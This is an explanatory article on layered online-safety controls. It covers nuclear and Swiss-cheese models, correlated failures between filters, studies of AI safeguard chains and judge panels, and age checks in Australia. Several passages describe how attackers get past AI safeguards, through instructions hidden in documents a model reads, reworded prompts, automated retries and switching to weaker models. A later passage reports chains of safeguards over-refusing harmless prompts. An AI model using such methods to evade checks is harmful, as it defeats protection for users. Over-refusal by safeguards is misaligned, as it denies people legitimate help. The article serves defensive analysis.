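# Defence in Depth for Online Safety: Guardrails, Safety Nets and What Happens When Filters Fail

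## What defence in depth means in online safety

Defence in depth is the practice of protecting people with several different controls in a row, so that when one lets a harm through, another can still stop it, limit it or help repair it. Engineers developed the idea for nuclear reactors, and it has since become common in accident research and computer security. In online safety, the hazard is the harm people do to one another through social platforms, messaging apps and AI services, including fraud, harassment, the spreading of sexual images without consent and the sexual abuse of children. A platform may check a new user's age, scan uploads, take reports from other users, remove a post, close the account that posted it and help the person it hurt. Each of these controls is a layer that fails some of the time.

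The people who run the layers work in a field called trust and safety. In *Approaches to Trust & Safety*, the field's professional body, the Trust & Safety Professional Association, describes the main job as protecting users from abuse and misuse through policies, guidelines, detection systems and product changes.

### Three older versions of the idea

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for the peaceful use of nuclear energy, published a full account in *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996). Operators should first prevent accidents and then, where prevention fails, limit the consequences. The agency divides that work into five levels, each of which comes into play when the one before it fails:

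1. Preventing abnormal operation, through cautious design and high quality in construction and running.
2. Controlling abnormal operation and detecting failures, through control systems and surveillance.
3. Controlling the accidents that the designers planned for, through dedicated safety systems.
4. Controlling severe accidents that go beyond those plans.
5. Emergency response off site, to reduce the harm to the public once radioactive material has escaped.

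The earliest version had three levels and ended with the plant's own safety systems. Engineers extended it after studying severe accidents, including the 1979 core melt at Three Mile Island. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster drew attention to emergency planning beyond the plant site. The measures for people already in danger came last, largely in response to accidents.

The IAEA ranks prevention first because a plant that has left its normal state generally performs less well, which makes later measures less effective and harder to predict. It still expects plants to have those later measures. Greenpeace's campaign document *India's Nuclear Disaster Plans, Out-Dated and Inadequate* (2016) quotes the agency's view that dismissing off-site emergency plans would be "inconsistent with defence in depth", even where operators expect the earlier levels to contain an accident. The IAEA's *Assessment of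 Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still uses the five levels, and the agency has recently advised focusing on improving mitigation as well as prevention.

The 1996 document also sets two conditions that are easy to forget when borrowing the phrase. The first is that the levels should be independent, so that a failure at one does not weaken the next. A fire, for example, can start an accident and also disable the equipment for dealing with it, so designers keep duplicate safety systems physically apart. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one weakness, or one method of attack, defeats several layers at once, and this is the main reason an extra layer can add less protection than it seems to. The second condition is that having several layers does not justify running the plant with one of them missing.

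The image most people now associate with defence in depth comes from the psychologist James Reason. *Human error* (Reason, 2000), written for doctors in the *British Medical Journal*, compares a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but unlike those in real cheese, they keep opening, closing and moving. A single hole rarely causes an accident. An accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment and let a hazard through. Some holes come from active failures, which are slips and rule-breaking by people at the front line. Others come from latent conditions that designers and managers create long beforehand, such as understaffing or an alarm that nobody trusts.

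The Swiss cheese model has roots in nuclear engineering. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, trace it to an evening in 1987 when the nuclear engineer John Wreathall, who was staying with Reason, drew overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee suggested the cheese image a few years later. Reason also kept both parts of the nuclear strategy. For him, managing error means limiting dangerous errors and, because that will never wholly succeed, building systems that tolerate errors and contain the damage.

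But the Swiss cheese model has a serious gap when applied online. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, observes that it directs attention to randomness rather than deliberate action. Unlike hospital patients, who don't seek out holes in procedures, people who want to get something past an upload filter look for holes and tell each other where they are.

Computer security specialists deal with such people all the time. The US government's standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), publishes a widely applicable guide called the Cybersecurity Framework. Version 2.0 (NIST, 2024) sorts the work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The first two cover setting policy and understanding the risks. The other four form the sequence people usually quote. Protecting means using safeguards that make an attack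 less likely or less damaging, detecting means finding and analysing possible attacks, responding means acting on an incident and containing its effects, and recovering means restoring what the incident affected. Organisations should be ready to respond and recover at all times, and some of the preparation has to happen long before an incident. For example, a companion NIST guide lists regular backups under "protect", although they are used in recovery.

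Applied to harm to people, the four functions are prevention, detection, response and recovery. Recovery does not fit online safety exactly, because NIST means an organisation restoring its own assets and operations. When a platform's controls fail, the person who needs to recover is usually a user or someone who has never had an account there. The nuclear scheme is a better guide on this point, since its last level protects the public outside the plant.

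### How the idea reached trust and safety

Misinformation researchers took up the Swiss cheese model during the covid-19 pandemic, when public health experts were using it to explain why people should wash their hands, wear masks and keep their distance all at once. In 2020 the psychologist Lisa Fazio argued that platforms and politicians should stop waiting for a perfect remedy against falsehoods and combine several "good-enough interventions". These included letters warning politicians that fact-checkers were watching them, prompts asking users to think about accuracy before sharing a post, and public corrections by other users. Bode and Vraga (2021) used the metaphor in the title of their article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *The Swiss cheese model for mitigating online misinformation*. Their later book, *Observed Correction* (Bode and Vraga, 2025), focuses on one layer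 and makes the case for users correcting misinformation where others can see it.

Misinformation probably suits the Swiss cheese metaphor better than some other harms. The damage from a false rumour grows with how many people see and believe it, so a prompt that discourages some sharing is worth having even if a lot still gets through. A sexual image of a real child, or a fraud that empties somebody's savings account, is a disaster for the victim even if it gets through all the slices only once. Partial prevention is therefore less reassuring for these harms, and more depends on what happens afterwards.

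Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, commissioned PA Consulting in September 2020 to map how platforms work, using desk research and interviews with key employees at several of them. Ofcom's *The A-SPARC model of online platforms* (2021) sets out the resulting model, often written ASPARC, which follows users and their content through six phases: access, sign-on, participate, analyse, respond and comply. The project did not cover access, which means getting on to the internet. The other five phases fit the four functions roughly as follows.

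| Phase | What happens in it | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-on | Registration, age verification, connecting with other users | Prevention |
| Participate | Posting, livestreaming, viewing and reporting | Reports feed detection |
| Analyse | Automated scoring, signals from users, human review | Prevention before a post is visible, detection afterwards |
| Respond | Removing posts or reducing their spread, sanctioning users, alerting police and safety partners | Response |
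| Comply | Appeals, audits, databases of harmful content, transparency reports | Recovery, for users whom the platform has sanctioned by mistake |

Ofcom wanted the model to provide a common language and show where regulation could take effect. The model does not measure how well any phase works, but the illustrated guide does describe weak points. Ofcom found that most age checks only asked for a date of birth, and a child who gave their real one could go back and enter another. Reported content typically stayed visible until someone had assessed it. Livestreams were published as they were uploaded, so filters could not check them beforehand.

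Recovery is the least covered layer. Appeals can correct a mistaken sanction, and some platforms direct users to charities such as the Samaritans, but none of the steps that Ofcom lists is specifically about helping someone harmed by a post after it is gone.

Trust and safety has continued to borrow from computer security. In *Learning from Cybersecurity, Preparing for Generative AI* (2023), a task force of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, recommended that trust and safety adopt some of cybersecurity's practices, including sharing information about threats between organisations. It also welcomed cybersecurity's recent shift from blaming users to making products secure by design.

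The practitioners' literature now gives design a place of its own. McLoughlin, Soon and colleagues (2026), in *Online Trust and Safety*, divide the subject into three pillars: safety by design and provenance (the record of where a piece of content came from), threat detection and analysis, and response and mitigation. A chapter in a collection by Menking, Levy Daniel and colleagues sorts the field's tools into detection, investigation, review and enforcement. Mitigation may well include help for victims, but unlike NIST, neither scheme gives recovery its own heading.

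### Guardrails and safety nets

A guardrail is a control meant to prevent harm, such as an age check, an upload filter or an AI model's refusal to carry out a request. A safety net detects, limits or repairs harm after a guardrail has failed. AI engineers often use "guardrail" more narrowly, for the filters that check an AI model's inputs and outputs. The wider meaning also covers controls on services that have no AI model.

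Whether a control is a guardrail or a safety net depends on when it acts. A scan during upload is a guardrail, but the same scan is a safety net if the platform runs it overnight on files that users have already shared. A ban can be both, since it limits the harm to the current victim and may also prevent harm to the next one.

Even people who work in safety can overlook measures that limit harm after something goes wrong. Perneger surveyed 85 people, mostly in health care quality and policy, who said they knew the Swiss cheese model well. Sixty-one agreed that a slice can stand for a barrier that protects patients, but only 14 recognised that a procedure for easing the consequences of an error is also a slice. Asked how to make the system safer, 76 chose plugging a hole and 27 chose adding a slice (they could choose both). The respondents were volunteers in another field, answering an untested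 questionnaire two decades ago, so the results are weak evidence about platforms. But if most of that group missed that the model includes limiting harm, the model alone is unlikely to remind people to build safety nets.

Hash matching is one of two techniques used both as guardrails and as safety nets. It compares a file's digital fingerprint, or hash, with a list of hashes of files that investigators have identified as illegal or that people have reported. Some kinds of hash still match after someone has resized or lightly edited the picture. The method is fast and makes few mistakes, which suits it to child sexual abuse material (CSAM) that circulates repeatedly, but it can't detect material that nobody has identified or reported before.

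A classifier is a trained model that scores content or behaviour for how likely it is to break a rule. It can detect things that nobody has seen before, but it makes more errors. The platform has to choose a threshold, the score at which it will act. A high threshold raises the miss rate, the share of harmful attempts that a layer lets through. A low threshold produces more false positives, which are harmless posts or people that the platform treats as harmful.

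Prevalence is the share of all content, or of all views, that is harmful. Analysts estimate it by drawing a random sample and having reviewers label each item, so the estimate includes harm that every layer missed, which a count of removals leaves out. If a platform's removals double in a year, it may have become better at finding harm, or there may be twice as much of it.

### One image through the whole chain

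Suppose a boy copies a photograph of a girl in his class from her profile and asks an AI image tool to turn it into a sexual picture. The result would be a deepfake, a synthetic image that shows a real person in a scene that never happened. Because she is a child, it would also count as child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in many countries.

The tool's refusal is the first guardrail. Its maker may have trained the model to decline such requests, and may have added a filter that checks the finished picture before the user sees it. Both can fail, for instance when the model misreads the request or the filter gets the girl's age wrong. The boy may also avoid both by finding a service whose owner never built them, or by running an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, run and alter outside its maker's control.

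He posts the picture to a group of classmates, where the platform's upload filter could stop it. Hash matching finds nothing, because the picture is a few minutes old and no list contains its fingerprint. A classifier does better with new material, but it may mistake the girl for an adult on a platform that permits adult nudity, or score the picture just under the threshold. If the group chat is end-to-end encrypted, only the participants can see the picture, so the platform's servers can't scan it.

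Now that other pupils have seen the picture, only safety nets are left, and the nearest one depends on somebody reporting it. Pfefferkorn's *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques* surveyed a group of online service providers and found that more of them use abuse reporting than any other technique for detecting abuse. It also found that their reporting tools do not consistently cover the kinds of abuse users may meet, so a classmate who wants to report the picture may find no category that fits. More likely, nobody tries to report it, because the others in the group think it is funny or do not want trouble. The girl may be the last to hear of it, and if she has no account on the platform she may be unable to report it herself, since most of the services that Ofcom mapped took reports only from registered users.

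Once a report arrives, a moderator has to review it and take the picture down. The time between posting and removal is the takedown delay, and in some countries the law now limits part of it. In the meantime the platform can use measures short of removal that TSPA's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety* describes, such as putting the picture behind a warning screen or reducing its visibility. This layer fails if the moderator mistakes the picture for one of a consenting adult, or removes the original post and leaves the copies. After a successful removal, the platform can add the picture's hash to its list so that the upload filter recognises the same file next time. A copy altered heavily enough will still get through, and so will any copy on a service that does not use the list.

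The platform then closes the boy's account. He can open another one under a different email address, or move to an app where nobody knows what he did. He also keeps his access to the image tool unless somebody informs its maker. The platform can also ban the wrong pupil, such as a friend of the girl's who forwarded the picture to a teacher as evidence, so the chain needs a working appeals process.

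The girl still knows that people she sees every day have looked at the picture. She may need someone to talk to, a teacher who will deal with the boys and the gossip, help with finding copies on other services, and the police if she and her family want them. A platform can provide only part of this help. The help can fail to reach her for ordinary reasons: she tells nobody, the school treats the whole thing as a prank, or the platform answers her report with an automatic message and closes the case while the school assumes that the platform is handling it.

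## How much protection an extra layer adds

Suppose a platform faces 1,000,000 attempts to post something harmful. It has three layers in a row, which miss 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the attempts that reach them. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The first layer lets through 100,000 attempts, the second 20,000 of those, and the third 6,000 of those.

If layers fail independently, the share of attempts that gets past all of them is the product of their miss rates:

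share that gets through = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

In this example, the share of attempts that gets past all three layers is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006, or 0.6 per cent. None of the layers is very good, yet together they do better than a single layer that stops 99 per cent of attempts. This is the main reason to build in layers, since three mediocre filters are usually easier to get than one excellent one.

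The calculation assumes that the two layers fail independently, meaning that an attempt that gets past one is no more or less likely to get past the other. The second layer in the example misses 20 per cent of all attempts, but the correct figure to use is its miss rate on the attempts that got past the first layer. Those may well be more sophisticated, and the second layer may miss 60 per cent of them.

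An extra layer can add far more protection if it fails independently of the others. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten techniques for making an AI system safe, each of which fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If all ten fail in exactly the same situations, they fail together one time in ten, and nine of them add nothing.

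### When layers share a weakness

Real chains fall somewhere between those extremes. In the three-layer example, suppose, again with invented numbers, that people use one method in 5 per cent of attempts and that it defeats all three layers every time. Those 50,000 attempts get through. The layers let through 0.6 per cent of the other 950,000, as before, which is 5,700. The total is 55,700, about nine times the original 6,000, and nine in ten of the leaks come from the shared weakness.

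The platform now has the budget for a fourth layer and two products to choose from. Product A misses only 10 per cent of ordinary attempts but has the same weakness as the other three layers, so adding it would reduce leaks from 55,700 to about 50,600. Product B misses half of all attempts, including half of those that use the shared method, so adding it would reduce leaks to about 27,900. If the platform tested each product alone on all the attempts, A would miss 14.5 per cent and B 50 per cent, so a buyer who compared test scores would pick A. But the protection a new layer adds depends on the share of existing leaks it stops.

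Moving a conversation into an end-to-end encrypted chat is a common-cause failure of this kind, because it disables hash matching and classifiers on the platform's servers at the same time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) describes others. The same trick often defeats two safety filters built on the same family of AI models. Two filters that cannot parse Telugu written in Latin letters will both miss harmful messages written that way, so miss rates measured in English are a poor guide to how well the filters protect Telugu speakers.

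The same book also describes a simpler problem, using illustrative figures. Checking what users type does little to protect an AI service if an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads later, because the check doesn't cover that document. In the example, adding the check reduces the success rate of such attacks only from 80 to 76 per cent.

Layers can also fail together without any shared trick, simply because some cases are harder than others. Suppose two filters each miss 10 per cent of harmful posts. Half the posts are easy, and each filter misses 2 per cent of them. The other half are hard, and each filter misses 18 per cent. Even if the filters fail independently within each half, together they miss 1.64 per cent of all posts, where the product formula gives 1 per cent. (These numbers are invented too.)

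Statisticians describe the tendency to fail together with a correlation, written ρ, which is 0 for independent failures and 1 when two layers with equal miss rates always fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that check the same input:

share that gets through = m₁m₂ + ρ √(m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂))

The first term is the product of the separate miss rates, and the second is the extra misses that result when the filters tend to fail together. In the example with easy and hard posts, ρ is only about 0.07, yet 64 per cent more gets through than the product formula predicts. With the same ρ and two much better filters that each miss 1 per cent, about eight times as much gets through as the formula predicts. So the better the individual layers are, the more the result depends on whether they fail together rather than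 on their separate miss rates.

### Twenty-seven programs that made the same mistakes

The classic test of independence comes from software engineering. In the 1970s, engineers proposed having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions at once and using the answer most of them gave. They expected teams that worked apart to make different mistakes.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27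 on a million random test cases and compared their output with that of a carefully checked reference program.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. If their failures had been independent, there would have been about 126 such cases, given their individual failure rates. At least three programs failed in more than half of the 1,255 cases, and eight failed together in two of them.

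Copying does not seem to explain this, since programs from both universities shared faults. The students had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Any capable person might make these mistakes, and having people work separately doesn't prevent them.

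Knight and Leveson had tested versions of only one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and they were careful not to conclude that running several versions is useless. Twenty-seven programs that fail together ten times as often as expected can still be a big improvement on one program. Advocates of the method attacked the study anyway, and the two researchers later published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing some critics of misstating what they had done. The argument is topical again because AI has made it cheap to produce many versions of a program, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out.

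A vendor that multiplies several layers' small miss rates to get a tiny combined rate is relying more on an assumption that the layers fail independently than on measurement. The NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify this assumption for systems that must almost never fail. Checking a figure like one in ten billion would take tens of billions of trials.

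### Shared failures among AI safeguards

Researchers have recently begun to measure this in AI systems. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied the checks that approve or block what an AI agent is about to do, such as deleting a database. One check was a fixed list of rules that matched patterns in the text of the command, and the others were AI judges, language models that read the command and gave a verdict. Of 560 actions that should have been blocked, the rules missed 13.4 per cent and one of the judges missed 10.5 per cent. Together they missed 1.3 per cent, almost exactly the product of their separate miss rates. But when two AI judges each missed 10.5 per cent, together they still missed 5.2 per cent, nearly five times the product of 1.1 per cent. Using judges from different companies helped little, if at all.

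Yang's results also include something close to the choice between products A and B. An extra set of rules cut the rule layer's own miss rate by a fifth but caught none of the dangerous actions that a panel of three AI judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns caught a few of those, even though it missed 86 per cent of dangerous actions when used alone. This is only one study, and nobody in it adapted their commands to get past the checks. The rules also missed more than half of the dangerous actions in a set from an area they had not been written for, so even an independent layer has to be good at catching dangerous actions.

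Adding more AI judges runs into the same limit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families to decide how one sentence relates to another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average. A panel of k judges is worth roughly k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes, where ρ is now the average correlation between two judges' errors. With the measured ρ of 0.39, nine judges are worth about 2.2 votes, and adding more judges of the same kind would never bring the total above 2.6. The task did not involve safety, but a service that asks several models whether a post is harmful relies on the same kind of panel.

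Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked whole chains of safeguards around two small, older AI models. On the weaker model, a chain of six safeguards let through 57 per cent of attacks. Combined results from attacks on each safeguard separately had predicted 47 per cent, and the best single safeguard let through 65 per cent on its own. The other five layers therefore helped less than half as much as the separate tests had predicted. None of the four pairs they tested did better than its stronger safeguard alone. Much of the overlap in the safeguards' failures seems to come from differences in difficulty, as in the example of easy and hard posts. Some harmful requests worked on the model almost regardless of which safeguard protected it.

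### People who look for the hole

Knight and Leveson's experiment used random test cases, so a faulty program met its weak spot only by chance. People who attack a filter can aim for its weak spots, so a miss rate measured on last month's attempts can become worthless as soon as they learn what the filter looks for. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, one filter with unchanged settings blocked every prompt carrying a well-known string of odd characters but none of the 100 prompts they had written in fluent English to get past it.

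In the invented example, 5 per cent of attempts used the method that defeats all three layers. If more people learn the method and its share rises to 20 per cent, the number of harmful posts that get through rises from 55,700 to 204,800, even though the layers are no weaker. With accidents, there is no reason to expect the dangerous cases to become more common because one of them got past the layers.

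Attackers can also try again, so layers that stop nearly every attempt still give weak protection against one persistent person. The three independent layers stop 99.4 per cent of attempts, which leaves a single try with a 0.6 per cent chance of success. Someone who makes n independent tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 0.006)ⁿ, which is about 45 per cent for 100 tries and about 95 per cent for 500.

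Real retries are not independent either, and here the correlation can help the defender. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a test in which attackers tried to take over AI models through instructions hidden in material the models were reading. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a single attempt succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time and 15 attempts succeeded 20 per cent of the time, while the formula for independent tries gives 38 per cent. A likely reason is that some targets give way quickly and others hardly ever do, so repeating an attack on a resistant target gains little. The formula is a reasonable first guess for someone who tries variations blindly, but someone who learns from each refusal may do better than it predicts.

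A limit on the number of tries is therefore also a layer, even though it never examines any content. If the platform locks an account after five blocked attempts, the chance of success per account falls to about 3 per cent. The attacker needs 20 accounts to get back to 45 per cent, so the limit's effectiveness depends on the checks that stop people from opening them.

AI changes this arithmetic mainly by reducing the time and effort each try takes. At 0.6 per cent per try, an attacker needs 167 tries on average to succeed. If each one takes ten minutes of rewriting by hand, that is about 28 hours of dull work, and most people will give up. A program that produces and submits a new version every second needs less than three minutes. The filter's miss rate is the same in both cases, but much of the protection in the first case came from the limits of the attacker's patience.

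A limit on one service also doesn't stop people from using another. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, found that the cost of breaking the safeguards of leading AI models varied more than a hundredfold, and they warn that people who are refused by one model can look for another. For someone who needs the tool only once and doesn't care who made it, the relevant miss rate is the highest one on the market.

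### What an extra layer costs

Even if more layers let less harm through, a platform has a reason not to keep adding them. Each layer also blocks some harmless posts, and nearly all posts are harmless.

In an invented example, 1 post in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 95 per cent of harmful posts (its recall) but also flags 1 per cent of harmless ones (its false positive rate). A million posts then include 100 harmful ones, of which the detector flags 95. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless posts. Of the 10,094 flags in total, 95 are correct, or about 1 in 106.

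Few people guess a number that low, because they judge the detector by its accuracy and forget how rare its target is. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999) examined its implications for computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, of which about 20 come from real break-ins. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false alarm rate of around 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. He expected that with many more false alarms than that, the person on duty would learn to ignore every alarm.

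Raising the recall hardly increases the share of flags that are correct. If the hypothetical detector caught all 100 harmful posts, 1 flag in 101 would be correct. Reducing the false positive rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent instead would raise the share to about 1 in 12.

The effect of a new layer depends on how the platform combines it with the others. If any layer can block a post on its own, adding layers catches more harmful posts but also blocks more harmless ones. Three layers that each wrongly block 1 per cent of harmless posts will together block nearly 3 per cent if their errors are independent. If the platform acts only when two detectors agree, the opposite happens. A second check with the same error rates, applied to the 10,094 flagged posts, would confirm about 90 of the 95 harmful ones and about 100 of the harmless ones, so nearly half of the remaining flags would be correct.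 However, the platform would then miss about 10 in every 100 harmful posts instead of 5. Human reviewers often do the second check, and at a minute per post, 10,094 flags would take them about 168 hours.

The product formula can also underestimate how often a chain refuses harmless prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a chain of seven safeguards on harmless prompts paired with harmful ones on similar themes. For 60 per cent of these harmless prompts, at least one of the seven safeguards led to a refusal when tested alone. The whole chain refused 83 per cent, more than it would have if the seven had refused independently, because some safeguards changed what the model or the later checks received. Without any safeguards, the model refused 8 per cent. These prompts were harder than everyday ones, but measuring how often a chain refuses harmless prompts still requires testing the whole chain.

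### Counting the harm that remains

So far every leak has counted the same, whether the platform removed the post after a minute or left it up for a year. A simple formula brings the safety nets in:

H = N × m × D(t) × (1 − r)

H is the total harm that remains, N is the number of attempts, and m is the share of attempts that the guardrails miss. D(t) is the average damage a missed attempt has done when somebody contains it at time t, and r is the share of that damage that later help can repair. Guardrails reduce m, detection and response shorten t, and recovery raises r. Banning people and limiting their attempts mostly reduce N.

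Because the formula multiplies its factors, halving any one of them halves the harm. But halving t does not always halve D(t), because damage builds up differently for different types of harm. Two invented cases illustrate this, each with 1,000 attempts, a miss rate of 10 per cent and containment after 50 hours. In the first, somebody spreads a false rumour about a local shop. The damage starts at zero and grows by one unit an hour, and a public correction repairs 20 per cent of it. In the second, somebody posts a sexual deepfake of a classmate. Most of the damage comes as soon as the first pupils see it, so D starts at 80 units and grows by only one unit every five hours. Later help repairs 10 per cent of the damage.

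| Change (all numbers invented) | Harm from the rumours | Harm from the images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 8,100 |
| Halve the miss rate | 2,000 | 4,050 |
| Halve the time to containment | 2,000 | 7,650 |
| Double the share repaired | 3,000 | 7,200 |

Taking the rumours down twice as fast reduces harm as much as stopping twice as many. Taking the images down twice as fast removes less than 6 per cent of the harm, and even removing every image immediately after the first pupils saw it would remove only 11 per cent. When the damage comes early and little of it can be repaired, most of the protection has to come before the post appears, which is the argument for strict guardrails against irreversible harms. This also affects how many wrongly blocked posts are tolerable. A detector that is right in 1 flag out of 106 blocks about 105 harmless posts for each harmful one. Each missed image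 in the example leaves 81 units of harm and each missed rumour 40, so a platform could justify about twice as much harm to the people it wrongly blocks when looking for the images.

These are averages, so they can mislead. If the attempts that get through come mostly from the most determined people, they may also do the most damage, which would make H higher than the formula gives. The factors also affect each other. A filter that almost never fails may discourage people from trying, which lowers N. N rises if the filter is leaky, because more people are drawn to try.

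For the rumours, a safety net can offset a large rise in N. If automation multiplies the attempts by ten and the guardrails stay the same, the platform can hold the harm at 4,000 by containing each rumour in 5 hours instead of 50. Faster takedowns cannot do this for the images, because with ten times as many attempts, removing each image right after its first viewing would still leave 72,000 units of harm. To bring the harm back to 8,100 with everything else unchanged, the guardrails would have to miss 1 per cent of attempts instead of 10 per cent.

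## Age checks, account checks and upload filters

Most platforms start by trying to find out how old a new user is, because many later protections depend on the answer. A child mistaken for an adult doesn't get the private profile, the limits on messages from strangers or the filtered search results meant for children. A wrong age is therefore a common-cause failure, since one mistake at sign-up disables several layers of protection.

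### How platforms check a user's age

The simplest age check is to ask for a date of birth, and many children give a false one. An analysis for the California State Assembly cites a 2025 survey of 10,092 adolescents aged 11 to 15. Of those under 13, 63.8 per cent used social media, although the main platforms set their minimum age at 13.

The Australian government funded a trial of better ways to check ages, covering more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors. *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings* sorts them into verification, estimation and inference, and concludes that checking ages is practical.

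Age verification means reading a date of birth from an identity document or an official record. The service usually compares the photograph on the document with a selfie, to stop a child from using a parent's passport. The organisers of the Age Assurance Technology Trial consider this the most direct method, with the highest assurance. It fails when a forged document is accepted, and it excludes people who have no document. It also creates a security risk, because someone has to handle the documents. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that attackers had broken into a contractor's systems and might have seen the ID photographs of about 70,000 users, some of whom had sent them in to appeal against a decision about their age.

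Face-based age estimation needs no document. The user takes a selfie, a model estimates their age from features such as skin texture and bone structure, and the service compares the estimate with a pass mark. The table gives results for a minimum age of 16 from the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025). The results are averages for six providers; the testers excluded two others that consistently did badly.

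| True age | Judged to be 16 or over |
|---|---|
| Under 13 | 25% |
| 13 | 38% |
| 14 | 59% |
| 15 | 73% |
| 16 | 86% |
| 17 | 91% |
| 18 | 98% |

The estimates for 15-year-olds were wrong by three years on average, and they must have tended to be too high for so many to pass. If the estimates had been too low as often as too high, fewer than half of the 15-year-olds would have got through.

The usual remedy is a safety margin, which the industry calls a buffer. A service for adults might admit anyone who looks 21 or older, refuse anyone who looks under 15 and send everyone else to a second check, such as showing an identity document. For a minimum age of 16, the Age Check Certification Scheme found that wrong admissions gradually disappear only at an estimated age of 19 or 20.

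The margin means that some people who are old enough fail the check. A 16-year-old whom the model correctly estimates to be 16 has to prove their age some other way, and teenagers are less likely than adults to own an identity document. Some systems were also less accurate for non-white users, and for women and girls close to the pass mark.

A wide margin can work very well where it is practical. NIST (2026) continually tests these algorithms, counting how many people of a given age pass at a given pass mark. In its "Challenge 25" test, where people have to look at least 25, the best algorithm wrongly admitted only 1.7 per cent as of May 2026, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. A shop selling alcohol can use that margin because its younger adult customers can show a card. With the same margin, a social network that admits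 16-year-olds would have to send nearly all its teenagers to the second check.

None of these error rates measures how well the checks handle deliberate deception. The Australian figures come from school pupils and mystery shoppers, and NIST uses photographs from places such as visa offices and border posts. Vendors are building defences against masks, replayed video and deepfakes, but a filter's miss rate against such tricks is unknown until it has been tested on them.

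With age inference, the platform estimates a user's age from account activity, so the user doesn't have to do anything. The platform can then ask users who are probably children for a selfie or a document. This spares most adults from proving their age, but even a good face check can't catch a child whom the inference step has missed, because the platform never runs it on that child.

### What Australia's age limit has changed

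Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required the main social platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from holding accounts. Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and more than 300,000 others by March 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. These figures don't include accounts the platforms missed.

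For *Early days, early insights* (2026), the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the law took effect and again about three months afterwards. The share with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent. The share who had used such a platform in the past four weeks fell much less, from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent. The law covers only accounts, and a child can watch many videos without one or borrow somebody else's.

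Half of the children who still had accounts (50.2 per cent) said that the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age. In addition, 37.1 per cent said that their account listed them as 16 or over, and 18.2 per cent said that the platform had estimated their age wrongly. The children could give more than one reason. Technical workarounds and help from parents were less common, perhaps because few children needed them.

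The biggest problem, then, was that checks had not taken place. A commercial survey that AdNews reported in *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) also suggests this. Only 31 per cent of children had ever had a face scan for age, and close to half of those said they had passed as over 16. If those answers are right, then out of 100 children, 69 were never scanned, about 15 were scanned and passed, and about 16 failed. Using the same flawed scan on all 100 would have stopped about 50, compared with 31 if a perfect scan had been used as rarely as the flawed one was.

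Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Australia’s under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* that testers who had helped with the government's trial opened 50 accounts on nine of the ten restricted platforms, gave their age as 16, and were never asked for proof. The testers blame the inference step, which doesn't seem to pick out young users for further checks. This was a hard test, because a new account provides very little data for estimating age. But a child who has just lost an account will also try again at sign-up. eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* listed weak measures against new under-16 accounts among the failings and announced that the regulator was moving towards enforcement.

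The same figures are also the best argument for age checks. Account holding fell by a fifth in about three months, even though half of the remaining account holders had never faced a check. Age checks with large gaps still keep out children who don't look for a way around them, and most children are not determined to find one. Some will accept losing an account, particularly if their friends have lost theirs too. eSafety found that the share of children who thought most people their age used social media fell from 85.1 to 74.0 per cent.

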